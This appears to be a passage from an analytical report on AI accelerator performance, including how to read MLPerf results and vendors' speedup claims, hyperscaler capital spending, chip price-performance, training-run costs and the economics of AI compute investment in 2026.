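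Google also published ten results in v6.1, some on its Ironwood TPUs and some on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Google, 2026). In the new reinforcement-learning test, 640 Ironwoods reached the target in 18.02 minutes, according to Eastmoney's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026). Nvidia's fastest result was 10.44 minutes on 1,024 Rubins. Google's run took about 11,500 chip-minutes and Nvidia's took 10,700, so each Rubin did only about 8% more work per minute than each Ironwood, even though its peak 8-bit speed is 3.8 times as high.

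This comparison understates Rubin's gain, since the larger Rubin cluster probably wasted more of its time. A small gain is still plausible, because reinforcement learning leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Google generated code and trained the model at the same time, so its training chips spent less than 3% of the run waiting.

### What doubling the number of chips achieved

In v5.1, Nvidia also trained Llama 3.1 405B on 5,120 Blackwell chips. Doubling the number of chips cut the time from 18.79 minutes to 10, a 1.88-fold speedup, or 94% of a perfect doubling. Going from 512 chips to 5,120 gave 85% of a perfect tenfold speedup.

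The 10-minute result was 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell result from the previous round, which used 2,496 chips. Nvidia's figures allow a rough breakdown:

**1.42 (more work per chip) × 2.05 (more chips) × 0.94 (scaling loss) ≈ 2.7**

Both rounds used the same generation of chips. The 42% increase in work per chip came from 4-bit training and better software, and the rest of the gain came from using about twice as many chips.

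Doubling the number of chips helped less in v6.0. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips, 3.09 on 4,096 and 2.02 on 8,192, according to MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). The first doubling made training 1.79 times as fast, and the second only 1.53 times. For Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia reported 7.07 minutes on 8,192 chips. That run used 60% more chips than the 10-minute run and was 41% faster.

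These jobs are very small for such large clusters, so each chip does little computation between exchanges of data. A months-long run can process more text per step and so lose less time to these exchanges.

Nvidia got 97% of the ideal speedup when it went from 256 Rubin chips to 1,024 in v6.1. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 85% for Blackwell, because the Blackwell test used a different model and went up to five times as many chips. The largest runs in v6.1 used 10,240 Blackwell chips.

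### Where the tenfold gains appear

A newer set of tests, MLPerf Endpoints, measures inference for AI agents that write code and do office work. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin produced more than ten times as many tokens per watt as the GB300. Both systems ran Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and had to give each user an average of at least 50 tokens a second. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet Rubin's.

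| | GB300 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 | 0.67× |
| Requests handled at once | 48 | 1,024 | 21× |
| Tokens per second, all users | 2,210 | 41,414 | 19× |
| Tokens per second, each user | 56.2 | 50.4 | 0.9× |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW | 1.7× |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 | 11× |
| Tokens per second per chip | 46 | 1,294 | 28× |

The last two rows come from dividing the published totals. The gain per chip is 28×, more than double the gain per kilowatt, because the Rubin system used about 3.2 kilowatts per chip and the GB300 system used 1.25. Rubin was slower to start answering, with nine out of ten requests receiving their first token within 4.7 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds on the GB300.

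Other inference tests of the same two generations show much smaller gains. In the September 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, an older set of tests, Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 with 72 chips, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). That is about the same as its best gain in training, so inference alone does not explain a tenfold gain.

Comparisons between the GB300 and Hopper chips vary just as much. All of these are for tokens per megawatt:

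| Test | Model | GB300's gain over Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| AgentX | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Up to 15× |
| AgentPerf | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20× |
| InferenceX, fixed-length requests | DeepSeek-R1 | Up to 40× |
| AgentX | Kimi K3 | About 80× |

AgentPerf is a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and its figure comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. In February 2026, Nvidia used data from InferenceX, the SemiAnalysis suite that includes AgentX, to advertise a gain of up to 50×. An advertisement could present any of these figures as the improvement from Hopper to Blackwell Ultra, but the gain in training was just over 4× per chip.

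SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) also compared Google's Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300, running the model Qwen3.5 397B at 8-bit precision on each. With each user receiving 20 tokens a second, Ironwood produced 9,364 tokens a second per chip, the B300 8,925 and the B200 8,903, according to 卜's *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%*. The three chips were within about 5% of each other, and the B300 was almost no faster than the B200, which it replaced.

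Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic speed. Using the index and its data on chip sales, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Both figures cover all chips sold to date. The capacity to run agents per unit of computing power therefore grew about 1.8× (4.6/2.6).

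A gain of 1.8× relative to arithmetic supports the claim that newer hardware has improved more for inference than in FLOP/s. But it is far from tenfold, even in the kind of work where Nvidia advertises its largest gains. Rubin had no recorded sales in that period, so the index does not yet include its effect. Epoch AI expects growth in this capacity to slow.

### How a chip twice as fast can look 26 times as fast

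Response speed explains much of the difference. A chip generating text works in rounds, and each user gets one token per round. Every round includes a fixed time t₀ to read the model's parameters and exchange data with other chips. Each user adds a time k, so a round with b users lasts t₀ + kb.

If a service promises each user s tokens a second, a round can last at most 1/s seconds. This leaves room for (1/s − t₀)/k users. Multiplying by s gives the chip's total output:

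**tokens per second = (1 − s × t₀) / k**

If an old chip needed 6 milliseconds of fixed time plus 0.1 milliseconds per user, and a new one needed half as long for both, the new chip would be exactly twice as fast for any number of users.

| Promised speed per user | Old chip, total output | New chip, total output | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s | 8,800 tokens/s | 18,800 tokens/s | 2.1× |
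| 100 tokens/s | 4,000 tokens/s | 14,000 tokens/s | 3.5× |
| 150 tokens/s | 1,000 tokens/s | 11,000 tokens/s | 11× |
| 160 tokens/s | 400 tokens/s | 10,400 tokens/s | 26× |

At about 167 tokens a second, the old chip would spend the whole round on fixed work and could serve no users, so the ratio would be infinite. A vendor who writes "up to" can pick any point on this curve. Real systems are more complicated, partly because operators can divide a model among chips in many ways, but the Endpoints result fits the pattern. To meet the required speed, the GB300 system handled only one request per chip, while Rubin handled 32.

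Such a gain is real for a company that needs to offer that speed. A coding agent, for example, may make hundreds of model calls in sequence, so slow responses add up. A company that processes documents overnight can accept much slower responses and would gain far less from the new chip. Pretraining would also gain far less, because no users are waiting for responses.

### Power, price, precision and software

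How a company counts power also changes the result. Endpoints uses the power a system draws while it works, which favors lightly loaded systems because idle circuits use less electricity. AgentX divides by provisioned power, the amount a data center must set aside. If Endpoints had counted only each chip's maximum power, Rubin's gain would have been about 17–22× instead of 11×.

A newer accelerator can produce less per dollar than the previous generation. In the 8-bit InferenceX test, the B300 costs more per hour than the B200 but produces almost the same output. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood produces 50% more per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, so the B300's tokens cost about 30% more than the B200's. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300.

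Those costs depend on who owns the chips. The lower prices above are estimates of what an outside customer would pay. Using Google's own costs raises Ironwood's largest lead to 77% over the B200 and 130% over the B300. The lead also depends on response speed, and the B200 can perform better per dollar than Ironwood when the median response takes about 30 seconds.

The B300 does badly in this test because the test measures 8-bit speed, and Nvidia improved the chip's 4-bit speed. If the operator can use 4-bit numbers without making the answers worse, Nvidia's chips keep an advantage, since Ironwood has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic.

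Software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. In the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, new Nvidia software made the same Blackwell Ultra chips up to 2.7 times as fast, according to daily.dev's *NVIDIA Extreme Co-Design Delivers New MLPerf Inference Records*. HardverFokusz.hu reports that further changes had increased their speed by up to another factor of 1.6 by September. Comparing a new chip running current software with an old chip's results from a year earlier could therefore overstate the hardware improvement, because newer software might have sped up the old chip too.

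Comparisons can also understate a new chip's advantage, because its software is immature. Nvidia reran three of the v6.1 training tests on Rubin with newer software and got shorter times, though MLCommons has not verified them. Nvidia also expects both Rubin and the GB300 to keep improving on AgentX. The 1.4–2× gain in training may therefore grow, but Blackwell's 42% improvement between two rounds suggests an increase of tens of percent. That would still leave the gain far below tenfold.

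Performance also depends on how an operator divides the work among chips. In disaggregated serving, some chips read users' requests while others generate the answers, so neither job delays the other. SemiAnalysis found that, at medium response times, GB300 racks using disaggregated serving produced about 30% more output per dollar than Ironwood without it. Ironwood did better in many of the tests where neither chip used it. The September tests also used single requests instead of the long sessions typical of agents. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that many TPU customers had asked for results on these longer sessions.

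Finally, a model may be too large for the older system. Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes for its parameters even at 4 bits each, but a server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory. The model therefore has to be spread across servers, which communicate over a much slower network than the chips inside a GB300 rack. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs 0.8 terabytes and fits in one server. This probably explains much of the difference between the 80× and 15× gains over the H200 on AgentX.

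Throughput varies greatly with the model and workload, even on the same type of chip. In the April round, Nvidia reported that 288 GB300 chips running DeepSeek-R1 with no limit on response time produced 2.49 million tokens a second, or about 8,700 per chip. In the Endpoints test, each GB300 chip produced 46 tokens a second on Kimi K3.

### A rule for reading speed claims

The relevant speedup for training compute is how much faster new chips train the same model to the same quality than an equal number of old chips, with current software on both. If nobody has published such a test, the ratio of the chips' dense peak speeds at the precisions developers will train in is a usable substitute, though it is probably an upper limit. Gains in tokens per second, per megawatt or per dollar describe inference and do not belong in the formula for training compute.

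An operator of an AI service should instead compare systems on its own model, at the response speed its users need. A claimed gain is hard to use without the response speed at which it was measured. Nvidia, for example, has advertised a test by the cloud company CoreWeave in which Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Grace Blackwell on DeepSeek-R1. The Endpoints and MLPerf Inference results suggest that the gain could be closer to two times at another response speed.

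By this rule, a developer who replaced 100,000 GB300s with 100,000 Rubins could expect 1.4 to 2 times as much training in the same time. Getting ten times as much would take 500,000 to 700,000 Rubins, or somewhat more with scaling losses.

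## How much hardware are companies buying, and what does the money get them?

Nine large cloud companies are on course to spend about $957 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, roughly twice as much as in 2025, mainly because they are building AI data centers. Accelerators account for less than half the cost of such a data center. At late-2025 chip prices, $10 billion would buy a data center with the computing power of about 290,000 H100s.

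### The largest buyers

The research firm TrendForce published the $957 billion forecast in October 2026. It covers Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce expects the total to rise another 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. Three companies account for more than 60% of the 2026 total:

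| Company | July–September 2026 | Full-year 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta, Oracle and the four Chinese companies | | about $370 billion |

The last row is what remains of TrendForce's total after subtracting the other three, so it is only a rough guide.

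Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The cash-flow figures in its October results (Amazon, 2026) imply net purchases of $211 billion in the twelve months to September, up from $116 billion in the previous twelve. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that the company expects a significant further increase in 2027.

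Alphabet's spending rose in each of the last four quarters, from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that the company must spend $63 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to reach even the low end of its forecast. That would be 23% more than in the third quarter.

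Microsoft had forecast spending $50 billion or more in the September quarter but spent less, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026). One reason is that some outside suppliers of computing capacity will deliver later than planned, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the December quarter.

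The $170 billion forecast for Microsoft in *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) probably refers to the calendar year. Microsoft expects to spend more than $95 billion between July, when its fiscal year began, and the end of December. A fiscal-year total of $170 billion would therefore require spending to fall in the first half of 2027.

### What the totals include

Alphabet plans to put about 60% of its 2026 spending into servers and 40% into data centers and networking, according to a July research note from S&P Global (2026). At Microsoft, about three-quarters of spending goes to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs (general-purpose processors). Amazon's spending total also includes robots and satellites.

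Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is about 570,000 chips a quarter. Dividing Amazon's quarterly spending by this number gives $133,000 per chip, more than three times the price of a B200. Much of the money must therefore be going to other things, including buildings for chips that Amazon has not yet installed.

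TrendForce expects worldwide AI server revenue to reach about $479 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Even if the nine companies bought all of those servers, the purchases would make up only half of their capital expenditure, which gives a rough upper limit on AI servers' share.

Companies also measure capital expenditure differently. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes leased equipment, and its cash spending was $39.4 billion. Amazon's $220 billion forecast is for cash spending. Comparisons between companies can therefore be off by more than 10%.

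### Nvidia's sales

Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. This was 2.1 times as much as in the same quarter of 2025 and made up 93% of the company's revenue. The data center figure includes networking and other parts of Nvidia's racks as well as accelerators. Nvidia expects total revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the following quarter.

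Rubin's first sales brought in $20 billion, or about 19% of data center revenue, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Rubin racks are running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, but Nvidia has not disclosed how many racks it has shipped or their average price, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026).

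Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centers, buy a little more than half of what Nvidia sells to data centers. According to a September note by S&P Global (2026), they accounted for $48.7 billion, or 55%, of these sales in the quarter to July 2026. AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought the remaining $40.3 billion. Sales to this second group grew 138% in a year, compared with 102% for hyperscalers, so the hyperscalers' share fell from 59% to 55%. Nvidia's finance chief described a similar split in August (Estrada, 2026).

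Many of these other customers buy through server makers such as Dell, and their orders can take a long time to become working hardware. In the quarter to July 2026, Dell took $60.9 billion of AI server orders but recorded only $16.4 billion of AI server revenue. Its backlog was $95 billion, about 17 months of sales at that quarter's rate.

### The chips Google and Amazon design

Nvidia's revenue leaves out the accelerators that Google and Amazon design, which cost them far less than Nvidia's chips for the same computing power. Epoch AI values Google's TPU deliveries in the third quarter of 2025 at about $3.6 billion, based on the prices and quantities in its chip-sales database. Those TPUs had the computing power of 796,000 H100s. The same computing power would have cost about $13 billion at the average price of Nvidia's chips that quarter.

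Much of the difference is probably Nvidia's profit. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs. If that margin applied to the B200, which sells for about $37,000, producing one would cost roughly $9,000, or $3,700 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays its suppliers about $5,000 per H100-equivalent for the TPU v7, not including the cost of Google's own design work.

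Google has started selling TPUs to other companies. On Alphabet's July 2026 call with investors, managers said that these sales would be small in 2026 and much larger in 2027, according to StatementDog's transcript, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. They also said that Google's own frontier AI work would get priority for the supply.

Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. The company has not explained the increase, but TPU systems awaiting sale are a likely cause. Equipment that a company builds to sell counts as inventory, so Alphabet's capital expenditure would not include these systems.

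Amazon still offers its Trainium chips only through its own cloud service, but it plans to make them available elsewhere in late 2027. Bao reports that customers' commitments to spend on Trainium and on Graviton, Amazon's CPU, have grown more than 20-fold in a year.

### Who owns the chips

By late 2025, the five largest designers of AI accelerators had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 18 million H100s, based on the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Nvidia's chips accounted for about 63% of that computing power, Google's for 17%, Amazon's for 10%, AMD's for 6% and Huawei's for 4%.

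Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs until 2026, so it owned about 3 million H100-equivalents of its own chips, plus whatever it had bought from Nvidia. Hyperscalers accounted for 55–59% of Nvidia's recent revenue. If they also bought that share of the computing power Nvidia sold, they would have owned somewhat more than 60% of the world total.

Companies often use chips they don't own. Amazon signed new cloud agreements with OpenAI and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, even though Meta is one of the largest buyers of hardware. Google is temporarily using outside capacity to serve large cloud customers, and analysts on its July call asked about capacity from SpaceX. The number of chips in a company's own data centers can therefore be a very poor measure of how much computing power it can use.

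Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment (xAI is now part of SpaceX). Epoch AI says a data center typically needs about twice the rated power of its accelerators. By that rule, 946 megawatts would support about 390,000 B200s, or one million H100-equivalents, about five times what the original Colossus had in March 2025. The real capacity could be somewhat higher, because the rule includes power for cooling and the 946 megawatts does not.

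### Price-performance

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. It is easiest to compare as the price of one H100-equivalent, where a lower price is better. Epoch AI's price estimates give the following figures:

| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
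| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.54 | $10,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.33 | $5,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |

From the A100 in 2020 to the B200 in late 2024, price-performance improved 2.6-fold, or about 24% a year. It then got 14% worse with the B300, which costs more than the B200 but counts as the same number of H100-equivalents because that unit doesn't account for the B300's larger memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic.

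Nvidia's H20 is a more extreme example, costing $80,000 per H100-equivalent because Nvidia slowed the chip's arithmetic to comply with US export rules for China. Chinese companies still bought more than a million in 2024 and 2025, probably because its memory is faster than the H100's, which helps with inference.

The average price of an H100-equivalent across all the accelerators Nvidia sold fell from about $27,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $16,600 in the third quarter of 2025. Price-performance therefore improved 1.38× a year, almost the same rate as Pilz and colleagues found for leading supercomputers. Over the same six quarters, customers' spending on these chips grew 2.6-fold and the computing power they bought grew 4.2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounted for 66% of the growth in computing power and better price-performance for 34%, again close to the split for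 supercomputers.

These estimates are less exact than they look because Epoch AI uses the same average price for each type of chip in every quarter. Its data therefore reflect customers moving to better chips, but not changes in the price of any one chip.

### What $10 billion buys

Buyers cannot spend their whole budget on accelerators because they also need servers to hold the chips, a network to connect them, and a building with power and cooling. Alphabet's planned split shows the share of spending that will go to servers. Colossus's hardware cost about $35,000 per chip when an H100 alone cost $25,000, which suggests that chips make up roughly 70% of server spending.

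| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money for servers | 60% of the budget | $6 billion |
| Money for accelerators | 70% of the server money | $4.2 billion |
| Number of B200s | $37,000 each | 114,000 |
| Computing power | 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip | 287,000 H100-equivalents |
| Electricity needed | 1,200 watts per chip, doubled for the rest of the site | 270 megawatts |

The whole site costs about $88,000 per B200, or $35,000 per H100-equivalent, which is 2.4 times the price of the chips alone. With B300s, the same budget would buy only 247,000 H100-equivalents.

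At 40% utilization, the 114,000 B200s could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of 16-bit training in 90 days, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a year at full power would cost about $170 million, less than 2% of the original investment.

Switching to cheaper chips increases the computing power a budget can buy by less than the difference in chip prices, because the buyer also has to pay for other equipment and construction. Per H100-equivalent, the B200 costs 2.9 times as much as the TPU v7. But each B200 also needs about $51,000 of other equipment and construction. If that cost varies with a chip's electricity use, each TPU needs about $41,000. The $10 billion would then buy 190,000 TPUs with the computing power of 443,000 H100s, only about 1.5 times as much as it would buy with B200s.

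The most uncertain assumption is that accelerators make up 70% of server costs, because the cost estimates for supercomputers may be wrong by a factor of three. The site would have 205,000 H100-equivalents if the share were 50%, and 328,000 if it were 80%.

### Rising memory and rack prices

Hardware has become more expensive since late 2025, so the example is probably too generous for a purchase in late 2026. TrendForce blames shortages, especially of memory, for raising the average price of new AI racks. Microsoft cited higher memory and storage costs in explaining its September-quarter spending. According to Shilov, rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027.

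TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow 92% in 2027, to nearly $920 billion, while shipments grow about 36%. The average price per server would therefore rise about 41%. Part of the increase will pay for better machines, since customers are moving to racks with newer chips. A dollar would buy less computing power only if the average server's performance rose by less than 41%.

Sales figures for 2026 also show higher prices, but they don't show how much performance improved. In the second quarter, worldwide revenue from all kinds of servers rose 52% from a year earlier, while the number of units sold rose 15.4%, according to the research firm IDC. Revenue per server therefore rose about 32%, partly because expensive AI servers made up a larger share of sales. Dell's AI server revenue doubled, mainly because the company sold more units and to a lesser extent because prices rose.

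If the servers in the example cost 20% more with no improvement in performance, $10 billion would buy 256,000 H100-equivalents instead of 287,000. That is only 11% fewer because the building and network would cost the same.

Higher prices also inflate forecasts of capital expenditure. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, which adds about $96 billion. It did so partly because servers and components cost more and some suppliers are seeking advance payments. At least part of the $96 billion will therefore buy no additional computing power in 2027.

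One Rubin counts as about 8.8 H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as many as a B300, but it trained models only 1.4 to 2 times as fast as a B300 in MLPerf tests. A Rubin could cost up to $150,000 and still match the B300's price-performance on peak 8-bit speed, but only up to $60,000 to $86,000 to match it on the MLPerf results.

If a Rubin chip cost $80,000, the $20 billion of first sales would represent at most 250,000 chips, or 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Per dollar, a buyer would get 1.9 times as many H100-equivalents as with the B300, but about 20% less training on the median MLPerf test. Price-performance measured in H100-equivalents could therefore improve greatly even though many training runs would not benefit.

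### The cost of a training run

A training run uses only part of a cluster's life, so it costs much less than buying the cluster. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of a run by adding the share of the hardware's value that the run used up to the cost of electricity. It estimates that GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train and finds that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. At that rate, it projects that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

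The table below uses a similar calculation to give rough costs for newer runs. It assumes 40% utilization, a four-year hardware life and electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The second run uses 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount training compute would reach in December 2026 if it grew fourfold each year after Grok 4.

| | Grok 4, on H100s | 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, on B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 350 million | 970 million |
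| Hardware cost per chip | $35,000 | $53,000 |
| Cost per chip-hour | $1.10 | $1.68 |
| Cost of the run | $390 million | $1.6 billion |

If costs grew 2.4× a year from GPT-4, Grok 4 would cost about $310 million and the later run $1.1 billion. The newer estimates are somewhat higher, but the differences are well within the uncertainty of the compute figures. Reinforcement learning would probably raise the real costs because of its lower utilization.

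The estimates also leave out buildings, staff, failed runs and the smaller experiments that come before a large run. Staff made up 29–49% of the full development cost of the models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail.

A developer would need about 450,000 B200s to finish the larger run in 90 days. At the example's $88,000 per chip, the site would cost $40 billion, about 25 times the cost of the run. A developer without that much money has to rent the capacity from a company that has already built it, and pay that company's profit margin.

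## Why do companies keep spending, and can the spending last?

Companies keep buying AI hardware because AI revenue is growing several-fold a year and each company fears losing customers to a rival with more computing power. The spending can last only if revenue keeps growing at roughly that pace. Repaying what the nine largest buyers are spending in 2026 would take roughly $450 billion of revenue a year, under the assumptions set out below. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned revenue at an annual rate of about $107 billion.

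### The loop behind the purchases

More compute lets a developer train better models and serve more customers. Revenue from those customers attracts investors, and the developer spends both the revenue and the investment on more compute.

The revenue part of this loop has worked very well so far. OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 figures below come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, and its 2026 figure comes from Dina's (2026) *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Anthropic disclosed its accounts in its IPO prospectus in October 2026. Tully's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* covers the first half of that year, and Mowshowitz's (2026) *Anthropic Files Its S-1* adds the third quarter.

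| Company | Earlier revenue | Later revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion (2024) | $13.1 billion (2025) | 3.5× in a year |
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion (2025) | about $35 billion (2026, expected) | 2.7× in a year |
| Anthropic | $1.16 billion (first half of 2025) | $16.3 billion (first half of 2026) | 14× in a year |
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion (Q2 2026) | $16.8 billion (Q3 2026) | 1.45× in three months |

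Anthropic's revenue has also grown faster than its compute bill. At the end of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, but by the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.07. The number of businesses paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in less than a year.

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but nearly all of it is an accounting effect. Investors held notes convertible into shares, which count as a liability. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company recorded a loss. Excluding this and other noncash items, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

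Some of the financial results are weaker. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply, from about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz thinks its models had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical use, and expects growth to pick up again. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million. Both losses include pay in shares.

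Investors have noticed the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and more than $100 billion in its November IPO, while OpenAI has had to cut a funding round to $20 billion and give investors more time to decide.

Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless promised to buy far more compute. Anthropic's prospectus lists seven contracts worth $630 billion in total. OpenAI told investors in February that its compute would cost about $600 billion, and by July it had raised that estimate to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

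The companies selling under these contracts report the promised purchases as order backlogs. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that its commercial backlog was $625 billion, about 45% of it from OpenAI. Such a backlog depends on OpenAI's ability to pay, so it is not independent evidence of demand. Current sales are better evidence. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48% in the year to the September quarter and reached $33.2 billion, although that includes ordinary computing and payments from AI developers.

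### Why executives would rather build too much

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that investing too little in AI was a much greater risk than investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that it would be unfortunate if Meta wasted a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse.

The argument is about unequal losses. If a company builds capacity that nobody uses, it loses the cost. If it builds too little, it loses the profit it would have made, and perhaps the customers as well. Extra capacity is worth building if the chance of using it is greater than:

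**loss if idle / (loss if idle + loss if missing)**

In the second quarter, Anthropic earned about $2.07 of revenue per dollar of compute. At that rate, an idle dollar of compute would lose $1, while a missing dollar would forgo about $1.07 after paying for the compute. Buying the extra dollar of compute is therefore worthwhile if the chance of using it is above 48%. If running short also drove away customers worth another $2 in future profit, a 25% chance would be enough. This rough estimate is generous to the executives, since it ignores costs other than compute and assumes that the next dollar would earn as much as the average one.

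It also assumes that the company can survive being wrong. Microsoft generated almost $183 billion in cash from its operations in its latest fiscal year, so it could absorb a very large loss. A company that had borrowed to buy its chips might go bankrupt.

### Spending as a race

Each company's spending also changes what its rivals should do. Suppose two companies compete for a fixed prize V, the total future profit from AI before hardware costs, and each wins a share equal to its share of total spending. A company that spends x against a rival's y earns:

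**profit = V × x / (x + y) − x**

Its profit is highest when x = √(V × y) − y. If the prize is $1 trillion:

| Rival's spending | Most profitable response |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | $174 billion |
| $100 billion | $216 billion |
| $250 billion | $250 billion |
| $400 billion | $232 billion |
| $640 billion | $160 billion |

Starting from low spending, each company has a reason to outspend the other until both spend $250 billion. They then split the prize, and each makes a profit of $250 billion. If both spent half as much, they would still split the prize, but each would make $375 billion. But a company that halved its spending alone would make only $208 billion. With five companies, they spend a total of 80% of the prize, and each makes just $40 billion.

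Once rival spending passes $250 billion, the best response gets smaller, so a company that has fallen far behind may do better to spend less. The model also leaves out the possibility that spending makes the prize bigger. If better AI creates new markets, some of the money that looks wasted in the model is well spent.

Share prices on one day in September 2026 fit the model. AI executives had called for the industry to slow down, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Nvidia's shares fell more than 3%, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. We would expect this pattern if a shared slowdown would save chip buyers money and reduce Nvidia's revenue, but one day of share prices is weak evidence.

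Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would slow its development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research.

### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the largest buyers could pay for hardware with the cash their operations generated. But in the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Microsoft's was still positive, but a full year of spending at the rate it plans for late 2026, including leases, would exceed the cash its operations generated last year.

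The companies can borrow or sell shares to cover the gap. Borrowing is much harder for the neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out accelerators. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) traces their financing trouble to a rise in US interest rates late in the summer. By November, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record high. Borrowing is also expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

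Developers can also lease chips. A separate company borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to the developer for fixed payments, so the developer doesn't have to pay up front. In some arrangements, the debt also stays off the developer's balance sheet. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported lease of this type for Anthropic, worth about $36 billion.

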